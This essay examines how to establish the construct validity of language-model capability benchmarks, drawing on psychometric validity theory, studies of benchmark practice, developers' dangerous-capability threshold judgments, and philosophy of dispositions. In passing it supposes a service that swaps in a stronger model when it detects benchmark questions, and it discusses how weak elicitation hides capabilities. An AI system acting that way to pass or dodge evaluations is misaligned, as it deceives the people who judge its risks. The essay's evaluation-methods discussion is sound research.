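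When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor, and the network doesn't show which. Psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments, but by 1955 they would trust a high score over three teachers who called the child stupid. Trusting the score is reasonable if a great deal of other evidence supports the test. But researchers could defend any test this way by blaming the theory, so Cronbach and Meehl require new data after every change to the test or the theory. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed their advice to measure validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular tests is therefore unknown.

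### Agreement across methods, difference across traits

Two tests may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how to separate these by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. In this invented example, 200 models take tests of addition and vocabulary, each in a multiple-choice and a written form. The numbers in brackets are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

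| | Addition, choice | Vocabulary, choice | Addition, written | Vocabulary, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Vocabulary, choice | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Addition, written | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
| Vocabulary, written | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.40 | (0.91) |

The two addition tests correlate 0.70 and the two vocabulary tests 0.66, despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence that each pair measures something in common. The lower correlations between tests of different traits are discriminant evidence. These are 0.25 and 0.22 when the formats also differ, and 0.45 and 0.40 when the format is the same, so sharing a format seems to add about 0.2. With three or more traits, a tester would also check that the traits correlate in the same pattern whatever the format.

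If the correlations of 0.70 and 0.45 were swapped, the multiple-choice addition test would correlate more strongly with the multiple-choice vocabulary test than with the written addition test. A tester who looked only at the two multiple-choice tests might mistake their high correlation for a sign of general ability, when much of it came from skill at eliminating bad options.

Real tests often did badly at separating one trait from another, or from the method used to measure it. In a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself. Hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in a different apparatus. The wheel scores evidently depended partly on how animals behave in wheels. Campbell and Fiske also reanalyse a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, using three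 of the five subtests from a test of "social intelligence" and three of the five from a test of ordinary mental alertness. The social intelligence subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and each correlated as well or better with the corresponding subtest of mental alertness. Thorndike's data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

### Borrowing a human theory

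Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should build a nomological network before they build a benchmark. When people hear that a model can reason, they assume it can do much more than solve the test problems. They expect it to have the related abilities that a person who reasons well would have. Researchers can set out those expectations in a network and then check them. Freiesleben prefers networks to the approach of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who ask whether evidence supports each use of a score, because that approach gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

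Freiesleben suggests starting the network with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. The theory has three levels. The lowest contains narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor that accounts for why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task, check it against other benchmarks for the same task, and combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning. They would then test whether that score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is independent of emotional intelligence.

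Because the theory describes people, it may not hold for language models. Human reasoning and working memory may go together because of how brains work, and a language model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest this combination and expects that the network may have to change, but defends the human theory as a starting point because it keeps "reasoning" close to what the public means by the word. When results conflict with the network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since AI benchmarks are immature.

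Revising benchmarks whenever models' scores don't fit a theory is questionable when the theory was borrowed from research on people. Decades of data support the expected link between reasoning and working memory in people, but they don't show that models have it too. Researchers who keep revising benchmarks this way will eventually have ones on which models resemble people, even if the theory doesn't apply to models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) recounts an early attempt to apply the theory, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort the scores of 591 models into the theory's human abilities and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Their data favoured a general factor behind every benchmark, plus a mixture of reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

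### Separating capability from size

A statistical method that looks for what benchmarks have in common may find a general factor in language models that only reflects their size, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns tried to separate size from capability, and both from the errors specific to each benchmark.

The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of tests on open models that closed in March 2025. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that ask a model to, for example, count objects, detect sarcasm, or keep track of shuffled items. The standard method for such data in psychology is a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities. Kearns added an equation for size:

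- capabilities: f = w log n + ε
- scores: b = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters in a model, and w gives the rate at which each capability rises with the logarithm of n. ε is the part of a capability that size does not explain, so two models with seven billion parameters can still differ in ability. L contains the loadings, which give the weight of each capability in each subtask, and e is error specific to a subtask, such as confusing instructions. An ordinary latent factor model has only the second equation. A rival method from computer science, observational scaling laws, uses size but treats e as zero, so it counts every quirk of a benchmark as capability.

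Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy does not rise in a straight line but starts at the level of guessing, climbs, and flattens near 100%. If b is the accuracy and c is the fraction of answers that guessing gets right, the transformed score is log[(b − c)/(1 − b)], apart from a change of scale. On a yes-or-no task, this turns accuracies of 75%, 95% and 99% into 0, 2.2 and 3.9. A rise from 95% to 99% therefore counts for almost as much as a rise from 75% to 95%.

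In the ordinary model, fitted to the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One had most to do with counting and simple parsing, another with sarcasm and everyday causal judgment, and the third with following a situation through many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created by size.

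The thesis's own results suggest that transforming the scores, rather than adding size, broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a model that used the transformed scores but left size out, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size hardly changed this result. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something other than parameter count makes models good or bad across subtasks. It might be general ability, or it might be the quantity or quality of training data.

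The statistical comparisons are mixed too. Kearns's model did better than the version without size on two indices that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. To test prediction, Kearns held out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of results on the held-out subtask to predict the strongest 20%. The model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

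The study shows that a tester can model capability, size and error separately, and that capabilities estimated from several benchmarks predict results on a new benchmark far better than size does. It does not test a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Kearns let the data determine the factors and interpreted them afterwards, whereas testing a network would require specifying beforehand which subtasks belong together. Kearns rejects Freiesleben's starting point and considers it a mistake to apply whole theories of human cognition to language models.

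### Traits as causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring a trait if the trait exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They thought psychologists were wrong to look for validity in correlations with other traits, which may be useful evidence but do not make a test valid. In their view, researchers should study the process that leads from the trait to the score.

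On this account, a test can be valid even if passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the capability. Suppose models differ in how reliably they carry digits, and this reliability determines each model's chance of getting a sum right. Suppose also that a model counts as able to add if that chance is at least 95%, and that the pass mark is still 950 out of 1,000. A model with a 95.5% chance can add, but will fail about one time in five through bad luck. A model with a 94.5% chance can't add by this standard, but will pass about one time in four. The test is still valid because carrying more reliably causes models to score higher. This would remain true if one model had memorised the answers, since differences in carrying would still cause differences in score among the others.

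On the causal account, even a perfect match between score and capability would also not be enough to make a test valid. If the number of parameters in a model corresponded exactly to its ability to reason, counting parameters would identify the best reasoners every time. It still would not be a valid test of reasoning, because the ability has to cause the score, and here the number of parameters affects the ability. The causal account thus gives a reason to distrust an accidental match, such as when forty models happen to pass a test exactly when they can add.

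As Borsboom and colleagues state it, the account seems to count too many tests as valid. Differences in vocabulary cause some of the differences in scores on arithmetic word problems, so under it a test made of such problems would be a valid test of vocabulary, though few people would use it as one. To decide whether a test is good enough, a tester also needs to know how much of the variation in scores the trait causes and what else contributes. Campbell and Fiske's table helps to answer such questions.

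In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argue that a causal reading of a statistical model of how people differ does not carry over to what happens inside one person. Kearns's factors likewise describe differences among 4,395 models. They don't show that any one model contains a separate faculty for following shuffled objects, and Kearns disclaims any causal conclusion.

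### Whether language models have such traits

Freiesleben mainly objects that the causal account demands too much. Reasoning in people plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms, even if psychologists dispute the details. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Freiesleben puts the burden of proof on those who say that models possess such an attribute. They could refuse to speak of capabilities in models, but the word is useful for predicting what models will do. They could also identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but success on one set of problems does not cause success on another, so the account would no longer include a cause and would become a network account.

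Defenders of the causal account can reply that interpretability research tries to identify the components inside a model that produce a behaviour, and could in principle find the trait and trace its effect on the score. Freiesleben accepts this as partial support, but points out that the successes concern narrow things, such as facts about places like Paris, objects like the Golden Gate Bridge, and operations like addition. Nobody has found a robust correspondence between internal structure and anything as broad as reasoning.

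The reply is good for addition. If a researcher can disrupt the pathway that computes the last digit and watch the last digits go wrong, it is fairly clear what it means for the ability to exist and cause the score. But a benchmark compares models, and finding a mechanism in one model is not enough to support a comparison. If one model adds by carrying and another by combining an estimate with a last digit, they may not share a trait that one has more of than the other. A defender of the causal account would need to find something comparable in both models or limit the claim to models that work the same way.

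Borsboom and colleagues, whom Freiesleben quotes, doubt that a network of relations with other terms can single out more than a few psychological traits, if any. Suppose a network identifies reasoning as the trait that rises with scores in mathematics, programming and working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. "Having read a great deal of technical text" might satisfy all of those relations. The general factor in language models illustrates the problem, because general ability, model size and better training data would all produce positive correlations across nearly every benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl similarly admitted that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety was only when they knew all the laws that involved it.

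Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. Researchers can easily give a language model hundreds of benchmarks, and a richer network should leave fewer candidate explanations. This is true where the candidates lead to different predictions. If reading technical text were the explanation, models should do much worse on logic puzzles about unfamiliar subjects. But extra benchmarks cannot separate two things that always rise together in the available models. To separate them, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed, for instance by training models of the same size on different data. Such an experiment tests for causes, even if researchers run it to improve a network.

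### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for networks would be much stronger if researchers wrote one down in advance and it held for models not yet built. They might predict that, among new models of equal size from several developers, reasoning benchmarks in different formats will correlate more strongly with one another than with vocabulary benchmarks. If that pattern held for a few generations of models, "reasoning" would be a useful term even if nobody had found a mechanism behind it. A network that had to be revised for every generation would describe only the models on a particular leaderboard.

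An intervention would provide the strongest evidence for the causal account. Suppose researchers found an internal component in many models, and weakening it lowered scores on logic, planning and mathematics but left vocabulary scores unchanged. If models in which the component was naturally stronger also reasoned better, it would be hard to deny that the benchmarks measured something real. Evidence that each task depended on its own mechanism, with nothing in common, would count against the account.

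Developers could run a simpler experiment without looking inside the model. Cronbach and Meehl treat coaching as evidence for a test's validity if it improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, and as evidence against it if it improves only the score. A developer could train a model intensively on one reasoning benchmark and then measure it on several others. If all the scores rose, that would suggest a shared ability, though the model might have learned to exploit a format the benchmarks share. If only the first score rose, the correlations across existing models would probably come more from developers preparing for all the benchmarks at once than from a common ability to reason.

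## How the claim sets what the score must cover

A company that wants a model to total its invoices needs to know how often the totals will be right, not whether reasoning is a real trait. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two American specialists in educational testing, built an account of validity around needs like this one. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, rather than of the test itself. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turns this into a procedure in which the tester states the claim, sets out the inferences that lead from the test to the claim, and checks the assumptions behind each inference.

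On this view, the score has to match the capability only in the cases the claim covers. Suppose the developer of the addition model claims that this model, given this prompt, correctly answers about 98% of sums of up to ten digits. Then it doesn't matter that the model fails on 75-digit sums, that another model passed by memorising the answers, or that a different prompt would lower the score. The strict view would count all of these against the test.

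*The Benchmarking Epistemology* expresses the idea in a formula:

M ∧ A → I

An inference about a capability must follow logically from the measured performance and a set of assumptions together. For the same measured performance, a bolder inference requires stronger assumptions. If the evidence for some of those assumptions is weak, the tester should narrow the inference until the remaining assumptions are enough to support it.

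### From answers to a decision

Kane divides the route from a test to a decision into four inferences. For the addition model and the invoices, they are:

| Inference | From | To | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model's written replies | 980 out of 1,000 | The grader accepts correct sums and rejects wrong ones |
| Generalisation | 980 out of 1,000 | About 98% on all sums of up to ten digits | The problems are a fair and large enough sample, and the model did not train on them |
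| Extrapolation | Success on bare sums | The ability to add wherever sums come up, including on invoices | Sums in real work call on the same ability |
| Decision | The ability to add | Letting the model total invoices unchecked | The remaining errors cost less than checking would |

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The model might add perfectly but include a cancelled item in the total, so the extrapolation would fail. Or it might be as accurate on invoices as on the test, but the company might still be wrong to rely on it, since a 2% error rate means 200 wrong totals in every 10,000 invoices.

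Each inference also needs its own kind of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's framework, lists the training of markers under scoring, the plan for sampling questions under generalisation, and the realism of the test setting under extrapolation. A researcher who only wants to report accuracy on ten-digit sums can stop after generalisation, but the company also needs evidence from realistic invoices. It could go on checking assumptions forever, so it needs to set priorities. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends Kane's approach for doing this, since testers begin with the claims that matter most. For the company, the doubtful step is probably from bare sums to invoices, so testing a hundred real invoices would be more useful than testing another thousand sums.

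Messick counts the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The invoice example supports his objection. If 200 wrong totals drive away customers, the company made a bad decision, but the model is still right 98% of the time. Kane's version can allow for the objection, because a tester may reject the last inference and keep the earlier ones. The planned use may not change the model's accuracy, but it still affects how much accuracy the company should demand.

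### Tests that cover too little or too much

Messick describes two main threats to a claim about a trait. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the trait. For example, a test with only short sums underrepresents addition if the claim is that a model can add numbers of any length. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is too broad, so that scores differ partly because of something other than the trait.

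Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. In a history exam with needlessly difficult wording, poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam happens to get a piece they have already practised. For a language model, a grader that rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, such as "1 234", produces false failures, while leaked answers produce false passes. Underrepresentation also mostly produces false passes, because a model can do well on the part of the trait that the test covers and lack the rest.

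Whether a skill is irrelevant to a score depends on the claim. Messick points out that if an employer wants to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the reading demands of an exam are relevant. The relevance of arithmetic in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, also depends on the claim. A model that sets up a problem correctly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit. This is a flaw if the claim is about reasoning, so GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator. But if the claim is that pupils can trust the model's answers to their homework, the error should count.

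People sometimes disagree about what a capability includes. Skill in explaining mathematics to others seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers adopted standards for a broader trait, "mathematical power", that includes it. Testers cannot determine whether poor explanations should lower the score until they specify which of the two the test measures.

### Two claims from one score

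Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this approach to AI. They imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school pupils, and compare two claims that someone might base on its score:

- The system can accurately answer linear algebra questions from a textbook.
- The system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

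The textbook claim concerns what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, while the reasoning claim concerns a construct, which a tester can measure only through proxies. They consider the textbook claim fairly reasonable and the reasoning claim much weaker, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and an IMO score is weak evidence of these.

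They are right that the second claim requires a larger leap, but their defence of the first is shaky. They write that IMO problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra, but by convention the problems require no university mathematics. A person who can solve them will usually find a linear algebra textbook manageable, but a tester would have to check whether the same is true of models. This is easy to check by giving the system the textbook questions. A similar check for expert-level reasoning would require agreement on what that reasoning includes.

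Their longer example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer questions of this kind, a tester mainly has to show that the questions cover the three sciences fairly and that the result carries over to similar exams. To claim that the model is good at scientific questions in general, the tester also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as on the exams of real graduate programmes. To claim that the model has a general ability to reason, the tester must also separate reasoning from knowledge and memory, and would ideally have a nomological network that shows how reasoning relates to other abilities. A claim about medical diagnosis requires evidence linking scientific reasoning to medical reasoning, and medical reasoning to actual diagnoses.

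Salaudeen and colleagues start from the available evidence and ask what claims it can support. This suits AI, where the people who build a benchmark are seldom the ones who make claims with it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short version for policymakers, gives the example that a model's accuracy at arithmetic may show that people can use it as a calculator but hardly shows that it is intelligent. The framework is less helpful for deciding how much evidence is enough, because its grades for each kind of validity are subjective, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge.

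### What 445 benchmarks provide

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark builders gather the evidence that such claims require. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. The table groups the review's main findings and eight recommendations by the step in Kane's chain that each affects most.

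| Step | What the reviewers found | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the claim | 61.2% of benchmarks targeted an ability made up of several others | Define the ability and measure its parts separately |
| Scoring | 40.7% relied only on exact matches with an answer key | Measure only the intended ability; analyse the errors |
| Generalisation | 17.1% chose any of their items at random; 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | Sample representatively; state the limits of reused data; prepare for leaked answers; use statistics to compare models |
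| Extrapolation | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting | Justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications |

The low figure for statistics is the hardest to excuse, because a realistic setting can be expensive to build but a margin of error takes almost no work to calculate. The review may also overstate how well the field does. It counted roughly half of papers as offering evidence of construct validity, but that half includes some whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

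The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, although companies rely on many tests of their own for safety decisions.

Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K is a good example of matching a claim to a score. They judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, though leaked answers have probably inflated later scores. They are more cautious about its creators' broader references to "logical reasoning" and recommend that the creators explain how word problems relate to such reasoning.

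### Ruling out and ruling in

Many decisions require the score to match the capability in only one direction. Someone who wants to rule a capability out needs a test that capable systems rarely fail, so that a failure is good evidence of incapacity. Someone who wants to rule it in needs a test that incapable systems rarely pass. Medical statistics calls the first property sensitivity, which here is the share of capable systems that pass, and the second specificity, the share of incapable systems that fail.

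Suppose 100 models take a test, and 10 of them have the capability. The test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. On average, the results will be:

| | Capable | Incapable | Share of the row that is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| **Fail** | 0.5 | 81 | 0.6% |

A model that passes is only slightly more likely to be capable than not, even though the test correctly sorts at least 90% of capable models and at least 90% of incapable ones. This is because of the base rate, the share of models that are capable. Incapable models outnumber capable ones nine to one, so even the small fraction of them that pass are nearly as numerous as the capable models that pass. But a model that fails is incapable more than 99% of the time.

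The low base rate of capable models also raises that last figure. A tester who called every model incapable without testing any would be right 90% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that a model is capable from 10% to 0.6%.

Testers can make a test better at ruling a capability in by making it worse at ruling it out, or the reverse. Suppose one model in ten has the capability, and 99% of capable models pass an easy test, along with 40% of incapable ones. Only about 22% of the models that pass are capable, so a pass is weak evidence of the capability, but a failure nearly rules it out, because only about one in 540 of the models that fail is capable. If 50% of capable models and 1% of incapable ones pass a harder test, about 85% of the models that pass are capable, but so is about one in 19 of those that fail.

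In the strict view's terms, a benchmark can rule out a capability only if passing is nearly necessary for it, and can rule one in only if passing is nearly sufficient. A flaw that ruins a benchmark for one purpose may therefore be harmless for the other. If the answers have leaked, a pass may be no evidence of the capability, but a failure is at least as strong evidence of its absence as before, because the model failed even with the answers in its training data. If the grader rejects answers in unusual formats, a failure becomes weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a pass is still as good evidence that the model has it.

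### Dangerous capabilities

AI developers make these two kinds of inference when they decide how dangerous a new model is. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI placed the models below Critical because in testing they "were unable to carry out" autonomous, end-to-end attacks on such targets. This conclusion rules out a capability, so it depends on the test's sensitivity.

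OpenAI could not do the same for its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that early results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI did not claim that Astra had the capability, but the possibility was enough for it to tighten security and pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

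On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 had, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

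The new flaws are far better evidence than the perfect score. A model can pass ExploitBench by remembering published attacks, but there are none to remember for a flaw that nobody knows about. An incapable model would almost never produce an attack on such a flaw, so a few successes are enough to show capability. Applying the threshold still requires some extrapolation, because it refers to "many" critical systems and the announcement describes successes against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could reasonably accept that gap, since a mistake would have led to some unnecessary safeguards.

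Anthropic's recent judgments about chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, are mostly that a model lacks a capability. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with making known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 in the model's June 2026 system card, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". A review by the outside group MCNAIR found that this conclusion rested mostly on what the model failed to do in sessions with experts and non-experts, such as show strategic judgment or produce expert-level ideas.

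Such failures are convincing only if a model with CB-2 capabilities would have succeeded, which is hard to establish. Doctors estimate a test's sensitivity by giving it to patients who they know have the disease. If no model is known to have crossed CB-2, evaluators can't calibrate their test this way. Human experts are a partial substitute, since a model's failure on a task that weapons specialists often fail doesn't rule much out. Weak elicitation, such as poor prompts or too little time, also lowers sensitivity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes a similar problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model was bad at predicting events in young people's lives, and some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too little data or a missing important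 variable.

Ruling out a capability also gets harder as models improve, because the base rate of capable models rises. On the test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 0.6% of the models that fail are in fact capable if a tenth of frontier models are capable, about 5% if half are, and a third if nine in ten are. Failing the same test is therefore much less reassuring for this year's models than it was for last year's. This may be part of why Anthropic found its June judgment less clear than earlier ones.

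An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias these findings toward "not crossed". That is true if developers assume a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, but they do not always assume this. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model crossed an earlier weapons threshold, and released it with the stricter safeguards the threshold required. Developers also write of "treating" a model as capable, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5 and CB-1. A developer can treat a model as capable without asserting that it has the capability.

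Even a 0.6% chance that the model is capable may be too high. Safeguards that would prevent the harm entirely are worth their cost if that chance, multiplied by the harm the model would do, exceeds the cost. At 0.6%, the harm must be more than about 163 times the cost of the safeguards, which is plausible for a biological weapon. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide how much risk they will accept before they look at the evidence, and to demand more evidence where more harm is possible. Anthropic has moved in this direction. *Section 2*, which summarizes the risk evaluations in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds and more on overall risk.

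### Shrinking the claim

If a score only has to match what a developer claims, the developer can apparently defend any benchmark by claiming less. When the addition model fails on long sums, the developer can limit the claim to short sums. If the model fails on some of those too, the developer can claim only that it got 980 of these 1,000 problems right on one particular day. The evidence fully supports that claim, but the claim is as worthless as the operationist's definition of "can add".

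Kane replies that ambitious claims are harder to support but more useful. The company with the invoices cannot base a decision on Tuesday's result alone, so a developer who claims no more than that has lost the customer. The claim must be broad enough to support the customer's decision. A developer can honestly narrow a claim as long as they really give up the broader one. The abuse is defending the narrow claim to critics while selling the broad one to everybody else. Stanford HAI describes companies that test models on narrow tasks and then advertise "reasoning" or "understanding". Kane's approach addresses this by not counting a poorly defined interpretation as valid, so "graduate-level reasoning" fails until someone spells out what it means.

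A subtler abuse is to narrow the claim after seeing the results. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right, whatever their kind, and the developer sorts the 1,000 problems into 20 kinds of 50 each. The model has about an even chance of scoring at least 98% on one or more kinds by luck alone. The developer could then claim near-perfect accuracy on one of those kinds, and the existing data would seem to support it. Testing the narrowed claim on new problems avoids this mistake.

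A harder complaint to answer is that this approach says little about what a capability is. Freiesleben makes this complaint about "reasoning", and defenders of the causal account could make it about any trait. Salaudeen and colleagues are willing to leave that question open for some purposes. For example, they would accept using IMO scores to predict scores on linear algebra questions if the predictions were reliable, even if nobody could say what the IMO measures.

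That is reasonable while the prediction holds, but a purely statistical link, like the match among the forty models, may break without warning. Kane's approach allows the assumptions in A to include an explanation of why the two scores go together, but that explanation has to come from elsewhere. Claims about untested conditions, such as that a model could add if it had more time or a better prompt, also need an explanation from elsewhere, because no rule for matching evidence to claims settles what makes them true.

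## Capabilities as dispositions

The claim that a model could add if it had a better prompt is about what would happen in conditions that nobody has set up. Similarly, a wine glass that never leaves its shelf is still fragile, because it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions, and if capabilities are dispositions too, "can add" is the same kind of term as "fragile".

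The obvious way to define a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, sets out in order to reject:

Something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus.

Defining a disposition by what would have happened deals with Carnap's example of a match that burned up without ever being put in water. The match was not soluble, because it would not have dissolved. Likewise, a model that its developer deleted before testing could add if it would have got the sums right.

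### When striking the glass changes it

The philosopher C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that the conditional in this definition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition, as Schrenk (2010) puts it in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead wire live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is dead until then, even though it would carry current if touched. The machine can also run in reverse and cut off a live wire at the first touch, so the wire is live but would not carry current if touched. Lewis points out that the reverse machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

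In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it if anything strikes it. The glass would not break, but it is a perfect duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis holds that two things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too. His repaired definition requires the glass to have some internal property that would combine with the blow to break it if the glass kept that property for long enough.

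A benchmark can have the same problem. Suppose a company runs a cheap model that cannot add, but swaps in a better one whenever it detects benchmark questions. Like the dead wire, the service would pass any test but cannot add at other times.

Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a different problem, which he calls masking. When a glass cup breaks, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way together. A packing company fills the cup with a support that stops it deforming. The cup would now survive a blow, but it is as fragile as before. Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the cup keeps its internal structure throughout. Alexander Bird, who calls such packing an antidote, argued in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998) that Lewis's definition still fails. Johnston also describes the opposite case, in which a sturdy gold chalice only mimics fragility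 because an angel who dislikes it shatters it when it falls.

An app that deletes every digit from a model's replies would mask the model's ability to add, causing a false failure on an addition test. A model that cannot add would mimic one that can, and falsely pass the test, if an office worker secretly intercepted the sums and typed in the totals.

Some philosophers still defend the simple definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Choi and Gundersen hold that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without its packing. Each of these dispositions matches its own conditional. This is a sensible way to talk about models, because "it can add through this app" and "it can add without the filter" are separate, useful claims. But it is difficult to list every kind of interference in advance. If a developer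 says that a model can add "under normal conditions", and then calls conditions abnormal whenever the model fails, no failure could disprove the claim.

### Neither one case nor all of them

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) raises a further problem that bears directly on whether a score must hold in every case. Its example is a sturdy concrete block that survives almost any blow but would break if it fell onto one corner at exactly the right angle and force. The block is not fragile, despite that weakness. A crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar kind of fall. Manley and Wasserman conclude that a thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible falls.

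Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the idea but finds a flaw in how they apply it. Their version counts a type of fall only if the object would break every time in falls of that type. If a plate had a 99% chance of breaking in each type of fall, no type would count, and the plate would not be fragile on their version. Vetter would count individual possible falls instead, and the plate breaks in nearly all of those. Many language models resemble the plate because they choose their words partly at random. A model with a 99% chance of getting each sum right can surely add, although it is not certain to get any particular sum right.

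On this account, a single sum, right or wrong, does not show whether a model can add. A benchmark score seems a suitable measure because it estimates a proportion, but there is no neutral way to count the cases. According to the encyclopedia, they are infinite in number and some may matter more than others. The problem arises even with a finite set of sums. Suppose a model fails only when both numbers have ten digits. If a tester picks both numbers at random from all those with up to ten digits, the model gets about 19% of the sums right. If the tester first picks a length from one to ten digits at random and then picks two numbers of that length, the model gets 90% right.

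### What a model would do if it "tried"

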